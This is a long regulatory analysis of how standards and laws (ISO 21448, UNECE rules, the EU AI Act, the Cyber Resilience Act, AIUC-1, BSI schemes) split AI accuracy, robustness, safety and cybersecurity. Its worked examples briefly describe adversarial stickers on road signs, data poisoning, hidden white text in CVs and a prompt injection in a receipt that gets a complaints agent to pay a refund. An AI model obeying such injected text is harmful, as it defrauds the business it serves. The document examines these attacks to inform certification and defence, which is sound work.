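A sticker that makes a model misread a road sign is hard to assign to either safety or cybersecurity, because nobody breaks into a computer. The camera records the sign correctly and the software runs as designed, but the model gives the wrong answer. This is a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, and the altered sign could count as a triggering condition, as glare does. But in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found that the 2019 version of the standard had no strict criteria for adversarial examples. The review leaves out security threats on the grounds that they affect all systems, not only machine learning.

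*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) comes closest to assigning such attacks to a standard. It describes ISO/SAE 21434 as a standard for managing security risk during development that does not cover specific attacks. It therefore applies the ISO 21448 process to attacks on sensors. Engineers assume that an attacker has compromised some of the sensors, find out whether the vehicle stays safe, and change the design if it does not. This is a good way to find out how much damage an attack could do, but it does not show how easy the attack is, so the manufacturer still needs a feasibility rating from a cybersecurity analysis.

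ISO/PAS 8800 offers little help with this division of work. None of its clause or annex titles mentions security, and its table of related publications includes no cybersecurity standard. *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, from the trade site Automotive IQ, says the document emphasises robust cybersecurity measures. If it does, those measures are in clauses about other subjects. A manufacturer should not assume that compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 covers attacks.

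Regulation 155 can be read as covering or excluding stickers on road signs. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign does not obviously threaten a component. But the regulation's definition of a threat is much wider and includes any potential cause of an incident that may harm a person. Annex 5 also lists "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker similarly manipulates what a camera collects, although that entry's heading is about physical manipulation of systems and no entry mentions road signs.

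The countermeasures fit less well. For physical manipulation, the annex requires measures against unauthorised access, but the person with the sticker never touches the car. For false messages, the vehicle has to verify their authenticity, which it cannot do with a painted metal sign. Comparing data from different sources is the most useful suggestion, and it appears among the entries on manipulated vehicle data, alongside falsified mileage. A car that checks its camera against a map of stop signs could stop despite the sticker or the glare, if the map is up to date.

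On balance, Regulation 155 covers the sticker. The manufacturer has to assess every relevant risk, listed or not, and find another countermeasure if the listed one does not work. But the authority has no specific entry to check, and its tests start from the manufacturer's own assessment. It makes sense for the cybersecurity team to rate how easy the attack is and for the safety team to test what the car does. The manufacturer has to arrange this itself, because the standards do not clearly assign the work.

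### TÜV Rheinland's AI safety mark

A voluntary certificate may not fill the gap either. In 2024, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland set up an AI safety mark for Greater China, with rules written by Chen (2024), in *Certification Scheme for TÜV Rheinland China Mark*. The mark is not only for cars, but its reference list includes standards for automated driving. Applicants can take one of three routes:

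| Route | What the assessor examines | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The safety concept, then the finished product, including how it detects and controls faults | None |
| Management system | Documents, then at least one project run under the system | At least once a year, for one person-day |
| Product, based on tests | The software, the model on independent test data, and the whole system | None |

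Certificates last three years on every route. On the test-based route, an applicant whose product fails has up to six months to fix it for a second round, and a second failure means rejection. This prevents the unlimited reruns that Littlewood and Wright warned about, but only within one application, since a rejected applicant can apply again.

The rules do not require an attack test on any route. Their reference list includes a report on the robustness of neural networks but omits ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An assessor could add attacks when planning the tests, but a product can earn the mark without them. The mark's Chinese name contains the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a buyer could easily expect more protection from attackers than the certificate covers.

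### The UN rules on automated driving

The newest UN rules take a broader approach to safety. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set of rules, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and each party decides how much of it to put into national law.

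Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one fifth of them object. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which also require a safety management system (EUR-Lex).

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules start at Level 3, where the car drives itself in some situations but a person must take over in others. The manufacturer must use a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An auditor examines the manufacturer's safety management system, and test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria (UN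 News, 2026).

The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits automated driving, because nobody can list in advance every situation a vehicle will meet. It also makes the assessor's job harder, because it is more difficult to reject a system for a weak argument than for a failed braking test.

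Cybersecurity is much less prominent. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists six subjects, none of which is cybersecurity: driving requirements, interaction with users, manufacturer requirements, testing, the safety case and monitoring. In countries that apply Regulation 155, its duties continue alongside the new ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April 2026 agenda of the UN's cybersecurity group included a review of the cyber and software requirements in the automated-driving regulation.

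Separating safety from cybersecurity also affects which incidents a manufacturer reports. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit) reportable and delete a separate entry on manipulation of the automated system's control channel. A sticker doesn't threaten a control unit in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer could leave it out of its cybersecurity reports until it causes a crash or a near miss. The guidance was still under review in September 2026, with a vote expected in March 2027, so manipulated surroundings could still be added.

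Comparing the car with a competent and careful human driver may be the best protection against a sticker on a stop sign. Such a driver still stops, so if the car does not, an assessor can challenge the safety case without having to decide whether the sticker is a cyberattack.

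## The EU AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one article

The EU AI Act treats a sticker that makes a model misread a road sign as a cybersecurity problem. The article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among cybersecurity attacks. This wording applies whether or not the attacker uses a computer. The Swiss, Fraunhofer and aviation documents all put their most direct tests of such inputs under reliability or its equivalent.

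However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. It covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use or by product. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or identifying faces in a crowd. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. For medical devices, toys and lifts, in Section A of Annex I, Article 15 applies alongside the product law. For cars and aircraft, in Section B, Article 15's requirements apply only once lawmakers write them into the sector's own rules.

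In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to move machinery from Section A to Section B. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendments. The move took the building-site camera out of Article 15's direct scope before anyone had to comply with the article. The skin-lesion classifier from the Swiss papers would still be covered if a company sold it for diagnosis, because it would then be a medical device.

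### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The article uses the word "appropriate" six times in its five paragraphs and sets no numerical threshold.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum accuracy, and the provider has considerable freedom in choosing the metric. If 2% of the photos show a melanoma, a program that calls every lesion harmless is 98% accurate but detects no melanomas, so a doctor needs to know the recall for melanoma. Article 13, on instructions for use, also requires the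 levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, although there is no agreed unit for the level of cybersecurity.

In paragraph 4, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as blurred photos or a hospital computer that sends the wrong file. The provider may achieve it with backups or fail-safe plans. The system must be "as resilient as possible", which is stricter than the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. Taken literally, no system could meet this standard, because a provider can always add another backup, so an assessor will probably have to settle for what is reasonable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier work had paid them little attention.

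Paragraph 4 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the classifier misses 10 of 100 melanomas, and in 8 of those cases the doctor trusts it and orders no biopsy. The clinic's records then show 92 melanomas, of which the classifier missed 2, so its recorded miss rate is about 2% when the true rate is 10%. If the provider trains the next version on these records, 8 melanomas will be labelled harmless, and the new version will be more likely to miss similar ones.

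In paragraph 5, cybersecurity means resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial inputs, data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Model poisoning is tampering with ready-made components that the provider uses in training.

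The term "unauthorised third parties" is unclear in some cases. The paragraph should cover a job applicant who hides white text in a CV to raise its ranking, because the applicant has permission to send the CV but not to manipulate the ranking. A clinic that alters its own photos to justify more treatment is a less clear case, because the clinic is the system's user and not obviously a third party.

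For the skin-lesion classifier, the provisions divide up as follows:

| What goes wrong | Where the Act deals with it |
|---|---|
| The classifier misses melanomas in ordinary photos | Accuracy, Article 15(3) |
| It misses more of them when photos are blurred | Robustness, Article 15(4) |
| It learns from diagnoses that it influenced | Feedback loops, Article 15(4) |
| Someone alters a photo so that the model takes a melanoma for a mole | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
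| Someone slips mislabelled photos into the training data | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| The result is correct but reaches the doctor too late | Risk management, Article 9, and medical-device law |

### How safety comes in

The Act deals with safety mainly through Article 9 and has no separate requirement for it in Article 15. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them.

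Product law adds its own safety requirements. A medical-device manufacturer has to show that the classifier's benefits outweigh its risks to patients, and this balance depends on both the model and what doctors do with its results. The work is divided similarly for cars, where engineers assess the hazard for the whole vehicle.

Safety also affects which systems Article 15 covers, because a "safety component" of a regulated product can be high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this term because, according to its recitals, the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. An AI system used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider could try to use the exclusion by describing a warning system as a convenience feature, but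 the exception for dangerous failures should prevent this.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 for Section A products covered by laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Parts of Article 15 could therefore no longer apply to some medical devices, though lawmakers ruled out any reduction in the overall level of protection.

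### Who checks

Many high-risk systems can be sold without assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated under EU law.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider |
| Remote face identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body if the provider applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
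| Medical devices, lifts, toys (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product law requires |
| Cars, aircraft, machinery (Annex I, Section B) | Whoever the sector's law requires, without Article 15 applying directly |

The provider's own assessment is called internal control. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies the design and development process. The provider of the CV-sorting program therefore decides both how thoroughly to look for hidden text and whether its search was sufficient. Authorities can still investigate after the program is on sale.

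The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which include emotion recognition. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. A commercial provider with no such standards to apply would therefore need more than the self-certification that Autischer and colleagues carried out on their own emotion recognition system.

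For Section A products, the assessor must include the AI requirements and the quality management system in the normal product assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, they keep this option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A gap in the standards can therefore force a manufacturer to pay for an outside assessment.

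### Two shortcuts for cybersecurity

One other way for a provider to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 is through a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a framework for European certification schemes. Under the original text of Article 42, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a system with either document is presumed to meet the requirements to the extent that the document covers them. The scheme's references must also have been published in the Official Journal.

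This condition prevents a narrow certificate from covering every requirement. The first EU scheme uses the Common Criteria, a method for evaluating IT products and rating the effort needed to attack them. A certificate for the chip that stores a model's encryption keys would give little assurance about the model's training images. The provider would still have to deal with data poisoning and adversarial inputs, unless the evaluation had explicitly included them.

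The newer route uses the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) of 2024, which sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 42 under which a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. There are three conditions:

1. The product meets the CRA's essential security requirements.
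2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them as well.
3. The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition means that the shortcut legally leaves no attack uncovered. Under a recital of the AI Act, the risk assessment should also include data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A declaration of conformity is a short signed statement, so the evidence has to be in the technical documentation. Producing that evidence is difficult in practice because the CRA's essential requirements were written for products in general and give the manufacturer little help.

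The requirement to protect data against manipulation covers cases where an intruder changes training images on the manufacturer's server. It fits less well when someone adds mislabelled images to a public collection that the manufacturer later downloads. The CRA also requires due diligence with components from other companies. This could cover a poisoned ready-made model, but it is less clear that a folder of images is a component.

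Adversarial inputs fit the CRA's requirements even less well. Its rules on access do not stop a job applicant who hides text in a CV, since the program is supposed to accept CVs from strangers. The CRA also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read strictly, this could keep most image classifiers off the market, because researchers know how to fool them. But a vulnerability is exploitable under the CRA only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, so a manufacturer can argue that a laboratory attack does not count.

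| | Certificate under the Cybersecurity Act | Conformity with the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The system is presumed to comply | The system is deemed to comply |
| Extent | Only what the certificate covers | All the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 |
| Data poisoning | Uncovered unless the evaluation included it | Covered in law, but not named in the CRA's essential requirements |
| Adversarial inputs | Uncovered unless the evaluation included them | Covered in law, but not named in the CRA's essential requirements |
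| Accuracy and robustness | Still to be shown | Still to be shown |

The CRA route is therefore better for providers and riskier for users. An authority that fools a certified system could use the result to rebut the presumption that it complies. If the system is deemed to comply, the authority would probably have to show that the manufacturer failed to meet one of the three conditions. The CRA normally leaves the assessment procedure to the AI Act, so the maker of an ordinary CV-sorting program could use the CRA route and check the conditions itself.

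The skin-lesion classifier cannot use the CRA route because the CRA excludes medical devices. For products that can, the supporting standards are at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reported that the first appeared on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 in development. This first standard sets out generic principles for products as different as door locks, routers and password managers.

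### The harmonised standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the AI Act's harmonised standards in a joint committee. The European Commission reviews each standard after publication and cites it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The table shows the status of the most relevant documents in late 2026.

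| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, applicable as a harmonised standard since 14 October |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
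| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Public comment period ended on 15 July 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the October date for EN 18286. The standard changes less for Article 15, which concerns the AI system itself, than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with its claim that "This standard changes everything".

#### Accuracy and robustness

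The drafts on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. The Commission asked for the two subjects as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The committee planned to cover both in Part 2 of a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework, but it seems to have since moved them into new parts and started again. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the abstract describes a document about transparency. A July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, calls Part 2 "Transparency" and includes no part on accuracy or robustness. A few weeks later, DIN recorded the start of Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, both on the same date.

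Little is public about what these parts will require. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector. DIN lists no draft of either part. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a guide to robustness that is not legally binding. The guide refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness, but that part may be about transparency.

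#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity draft is far more detailed. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public preview of prEN 18282, shows that the main clause divides each of the five problems in Article 15(5) into the same five tasks: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. This makes 25 subclauses, plus one for generative AI. The Swiss scheme has five cybersecurity objectives, though it puts many of its attack tests under reliability.

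Before choosing measures, the provider must describe the system's circumstances and identify its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. A separate clause covers testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, as well as red-team tests, in which specialists play the attacker. It has subclauses on what the attacker is assumed to know and on acceptance criteria. These headings suggest that the draft addresses which attacker to assume and when a test result is good enough, two questions that EASA's security objectives leave open. The preview does not include the requirements under these headings, but DIN sells the full draft from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

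The definitions already have practical consequences. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits an imperceptibly altered photo better than a large pattern painted on a truck. But the relevant clause also covers model evasion, which can involve a change of any size, so a provider should consider the painted truck too. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system looks up while in use, such as a CV-sorting program's database of past applicants.

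Cybersecurity risk combines the size of a loss with the probability of an incident. As with the Fraunhofer catalogue, the provider often has to guess that probability. It is easier to estimate for CV-sorting software than for most systems, since the provider can search old applications for hidden text and count how often it occurs. The count would miss tricks that nobody has noticed.

The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It allows a provider to use a different technique when a listed one is not reasonably attainable, provided the technical documentation justifies the choice. This flexibility is sensible because defences against attacks on models keep changing. It also means an assessor will sometimes have to judge an argument instead of checking whether the provider took a listed measure.

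CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI Act standards. If the comment stage for a draft ends positively, they can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, a weak attack test that an expert pointed out in July 2026 may not be fixed until the second edition.

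#### ETSI's security-only list

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a separate baseline security specification for AI in 2025. Its 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions, cover a system from design to disposal, including staff awareness, threat assessment, the supply chain, testing, updates, monitoring and the deletion of old data and models. None is mainly about accuracy or safety, so a provider could meet all 72 provisions and still have no evidence that the classifier recognises a melanoma.

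Most of the ETSI list concerns how an organisation looks after its system, and one of its 13 principles covers testing and evaluation. The CEN-CENELEC draft is organised by type of attack and has separate subclauses for different kinds of test. Following ETSI's list would help a company prepare for Article 15(5), but would not give it the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

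### Should a standard set the numbers?

There are serious arguments against putting thresholds into these standards. Kuch and Kirmes point out that there is no agreed measure of robustness. Applications also differ too much for common limits, which is why the Fraunhofer catalogue sets none. This second objection is especially strong for the accuracy standard, which is meant for every sector, because no single recall figure could suit both a cancer test and a program that sorts CVs.

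Another objection is that a limit on missed melanomas is partly a judgement about how many missed cancers are acceptable, and a standards committee has no obvious authority to make that judgement for patients.

If a standard does not set a numerical threshold, the provider chooses one for its own tests under Article 9, and for most Annex III uses it then assesses its own compliance. This leaves the decision to the party with the most to gain from a low threshold. Standards can set different limits for different uses, as the German standardisation roadmap does for machine translation.

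The reply is convincing for accuracy wherever a use is narrow enough to have an agreed test set, so numerical thresholds fit better in sector standards than in a general one. A threshold such as "95% of attacks fail" means little by itself, because a provider can reach it by choosing weak attacks. A standard would first have to specify the attacker's knowledge and resources. It could also set a minimum effort for the tester, which would be easier to agree on than a pass mark.

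### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council name delayed standards among the reasons.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, such as CV sorting |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's main duties start, under the CRA as adopted in 2024 |
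| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under Section A product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The new dates may still be too early for the accuracy and robustness standards. EN 18286 took nearly a year to go from being sent out for comment in late 2025 to becoming applicable as a harmonised standard in October 2026. At the same pace, a draft on accuracy would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027. If the standard is late, providers must still comply with Article 15, but they will have no standard that gives them a presumption of conformity. Providers of face identification systems would also need a notified body, unless the Commission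 adopts common specifications in time.

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market at the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. An employer could therefore keep using a CV-sorting program put on the market in November 2027 for years without anyone having to test it for hidden text under Article 15.

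## Certificates and audits for language models and AI agents

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems with a particular use, such as sorting CVs. A large language model, however, learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so the same model can do many different tasks, such as ranking job applicants, explaining a tax form or writing software. Many companies turn such models into agents by connecting them to tools that let them send emails, change records or spend money.

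Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads the customer's email and attachments, looks up the order and can pay a refund. An assessor who tried to examine this agent with the methods used for the building-site camera would soon have difficulty.

### Why the camera's methods don't carry over

The camera's operational design domain lists the inputs it is designed to handle, with limits on conditions such as rain and tilt. The shop cannot write such a list for its agent, because customers can send any message in any language. It also cannot test every input, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of only 20 pieces. The shop can still state which subjects the agent should deal with, but this limits the agent's outputs rather than its inputs.

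The output is also hard to score. The camera's box can be scored by how much it overlaps the real excavator, but a reply to a complaint has no single correct version. A person or another model has to grade it, and graders make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain a false statement. A grader that catches 90% of these but wrongly marks 2% of the correct replies will report 18 false replies and about 20 correct ones, a total of 38, which is almost twice the real number. Another laboratory with a different grader could get a very different result from the same replies.

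The hardest problem is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Ordinary software can keep the two apart. If someone types a database command into the "name" field of a well-written web form, the program stores it as a name. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the text of the attachment as one sequence, and it relies mainly on its training to follow the shop's instructions and treat the rest as data. A customer can therefore attach a receipt with a hidden instruction to approve the refund. This attack is called prompt injection, and the job applicant's hidden white text is a simple example.

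If an AI agent pays a refund because of an instruction hidden in the text it reads, the payment is an unreliable result, a successful attack and a financial harm. The author of a certification scheme has to decide whether to classify it under reliability, security or safety.

### AIUC-1, a private standard for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the company presents AIUC-1 as an AI-agent counterpart to SOC 2, an attestation about a service company's general controls that does not cover risks such as prompt injection.

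LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces the January 2026 version, which has 49 requirements in six domains. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Domain | Requirements | One of them | How many call for tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | 0 |
| Security | 9 | Have qualified outsiders attack the system with adversarial inputs and prompt injections | 1 |
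| Safety | 12 | Detect and prevent harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Have qualified outsiders test for hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for security breaches, with named people responsible | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the system for cyberattacks | 0 |

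The number of requirements changes between versions. Zeltser puts it at more than 50. The numbering of the accountability requirements skips 7 and 14, so AIUC may have dropped or merged two of them.

The hidden line in the receipt falls under security, where outsiders test for prompt injection and the vendor has to monitor for it. The refund falls under both security and reliability, because a security requirement limits what the agent can access and do, and a reliability requirement keeps its tool calls within their intended scope. Ordinary software that holds every refund above £50 until an employee approves it, for instance, could do much to meet both requirements. This measure doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, just as the radar that backs up a camera doesn't depend on the camera.

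### Four, twelve and nine against 36, 2 and 5

AIUC-1 reverses the Swiss pattern, with fewer requirements for reliability than for safety or security.

| | AIUC-1 requirements | Share of total | CertAInty objectives | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 8.2% | 36 | 25.9% |
| Safety | 12 | 24.5% | 2 | 1.4% |
| Security | 9 | 18.4% | 5 | 3.6% |
| Everything else | 24 | 49.0% | 96 | 69.1% |

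Much of the reversal comes from placing the same subjects under different headings. The Swiss team put inputs outside the application's scope under reliability. The nearest equivalent in AIUC-1 is a pair of safety requirements on out-of-scope outputs, such as political discussion from a shop's complaints agent. The Swiss team, Fraunhofer and EASA put attacks on the model under reliability, whereas AIUC-1 puts them under security.

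AIUC-1 also has separate requirements for prevention and testing, such as one to prevent hallucinations and another to have outsiders test for them. Merging such pairs would leave 9 requirements for safety and 2 for reliability, one on hallucinations and one on tool calls. The Swiss scheme repeats its reliability objectives for small, large and out-of-domain disturbances, but nobody has a useful scale for ranking disturbances to emails from light to heavy.

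The larger difference is what "safety" covers. For the building site, it meant keeping a machine from injuring someone. Under AIUC-1, it includes preventing angry replies, biased or deceptive content, bad advice, and security flaws in the output, such as faulty code that a user runs. Some of these could seriously hurt someone, while others would mainly embarrass the shop. The two schemes' safety counts therefore cover different subjects, and a customer can't use them to compare the schemes directly.

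### What a retest establishes

AIUC-1 requires third parties to test for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations and problems with tool calls at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, describes certification as quarterly red-teaming plus an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. That comes to about 12 rounds of testing over three years, a period in which a product with TÜV Rheinland's AI safety mark would have no surveillance.

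Three months is still a long gap between outside tests of an agent. If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, customers could use it for almost a quarter before an outsider examines it. The vendor must also run internal tests before releasing any change that needs formal approval, which partly covers this gap. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

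The standard is less clear about what counts as failing. In LatticeFlow's copy, none of the 49 requirements sets a maximum rate of hallucinations or successful attacks. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists evidence that includes records of the testers' qualifications and independence, and a scope and method based on the vendor's risk taxonomy, which is the vendor's own list of the kinds of bad output that matter for its product. An incomplete list could narrow the test, although the standard itself names several kinds of harmful output that testers must cover.

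Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose which agent, tools and data flows to certify. The supplier of the complaints agent could certify a version that only looks up orders, then sell the shop one that also pays refunds. A buyer can catch this by comparing the tools and model versions in the audit report with those in the contract.

### Who pays, who tests and who insures

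AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Separate audit firms collect the rest of the evidence and write reports, but AIUC accredits these firms and the vendor chooses among them. Zeltser notes that the standard rests on AIUC's own authority, not an outside accreditation body's.

The company being audited is therefore a customer of both the auditor and the insurer. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Audit firms also compete for repeat business, and a firm that promises a fast and easy audit may win more of it. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

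AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money if certified agents cause damage. An inspector who only sells certificates loses little when a certified product fails, at least until customers notice, whereas an insurer has to pay claims. But AIUC has less reason to be strict if another insurer carries most of the risk. The policy's limit also weakens the incentive, because under a policy that pays at most £5 million, a £500 million disaster costs the insurer no more than a £5 million one. Insurance should therefore encourage careful testing for wrong refunds and leaked customer data, which lead to ordinary claims, more than testing for the catastrophic misuse covered in the society domain.

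Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society domains, because a vendor can sometimes meet their requirements with documents alone. In the January version, the two society requirements call for guardrails and documentation but not outside tests, so the standard requires the least outside evidence for the harms that insurance covers worst.

### The British schemes of October 2026

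One of AIUC's auditors is the British Standards Institution, which shares the initials BSI with the German information security office. It also writes standards and sells certification, so AIUC is not unusual in doing both. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the institution audits the vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, so a report that names the institution as auditor does not mean that the institution tested the agent against attacks.

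BSI also has its own schemes. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported their launch on 16 October. The descriptions in this table come from BSI's service pages, including its overview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

| Subject | What the institution examines | Against what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometrics | A system such as face identification | The EU AI Act | Conformity assessment that supports CE marking |
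| Performance of language models | A model that the customer has adapted | Measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose | Independent assessment |
| Product risk management | How the customer identifies and controls the risks of one AI product, model, module or system | NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Independent assessment |

Only the biometric scheme is a step towards a mark that a product needs for sale in the EU, so providers who need a notified body have a legal reason to buy this service. BSI is accredited for such assessments, but a provider should check that a national authority has also designated it as a notified body.

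The other two schemes are voluntary, and BSI calls them assessments rather than certifications. That label is accurate for at least the risk management scheme, because NIST's framework is guidance and has no certification route of its own. BSI aims this scheme at the many products for which the law requires no outside check. The scheme examines how well a company manages the risks of one product, so it is narrower than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the whole organisation. A good result would show that the furniture shop's supplier had identified prompt injection as a risk and assigned someone to deal with it, but not how often an injection succeeds.

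The performance scheme comes closer to answering that question. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes technical tests of whether an implemented model's outputs are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable in realistic use cases. Testing the adapted model makes sense because the shop's instructions and data narrow the task enough to make something like an operational design domain possible again. But the description does not mention attacks. A company that wants attacks included in the tests should have them written into the criteria, since realistic use by honest shoppers would contain few hidden instructions.

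### The EU code of practice: safety and security mitigations

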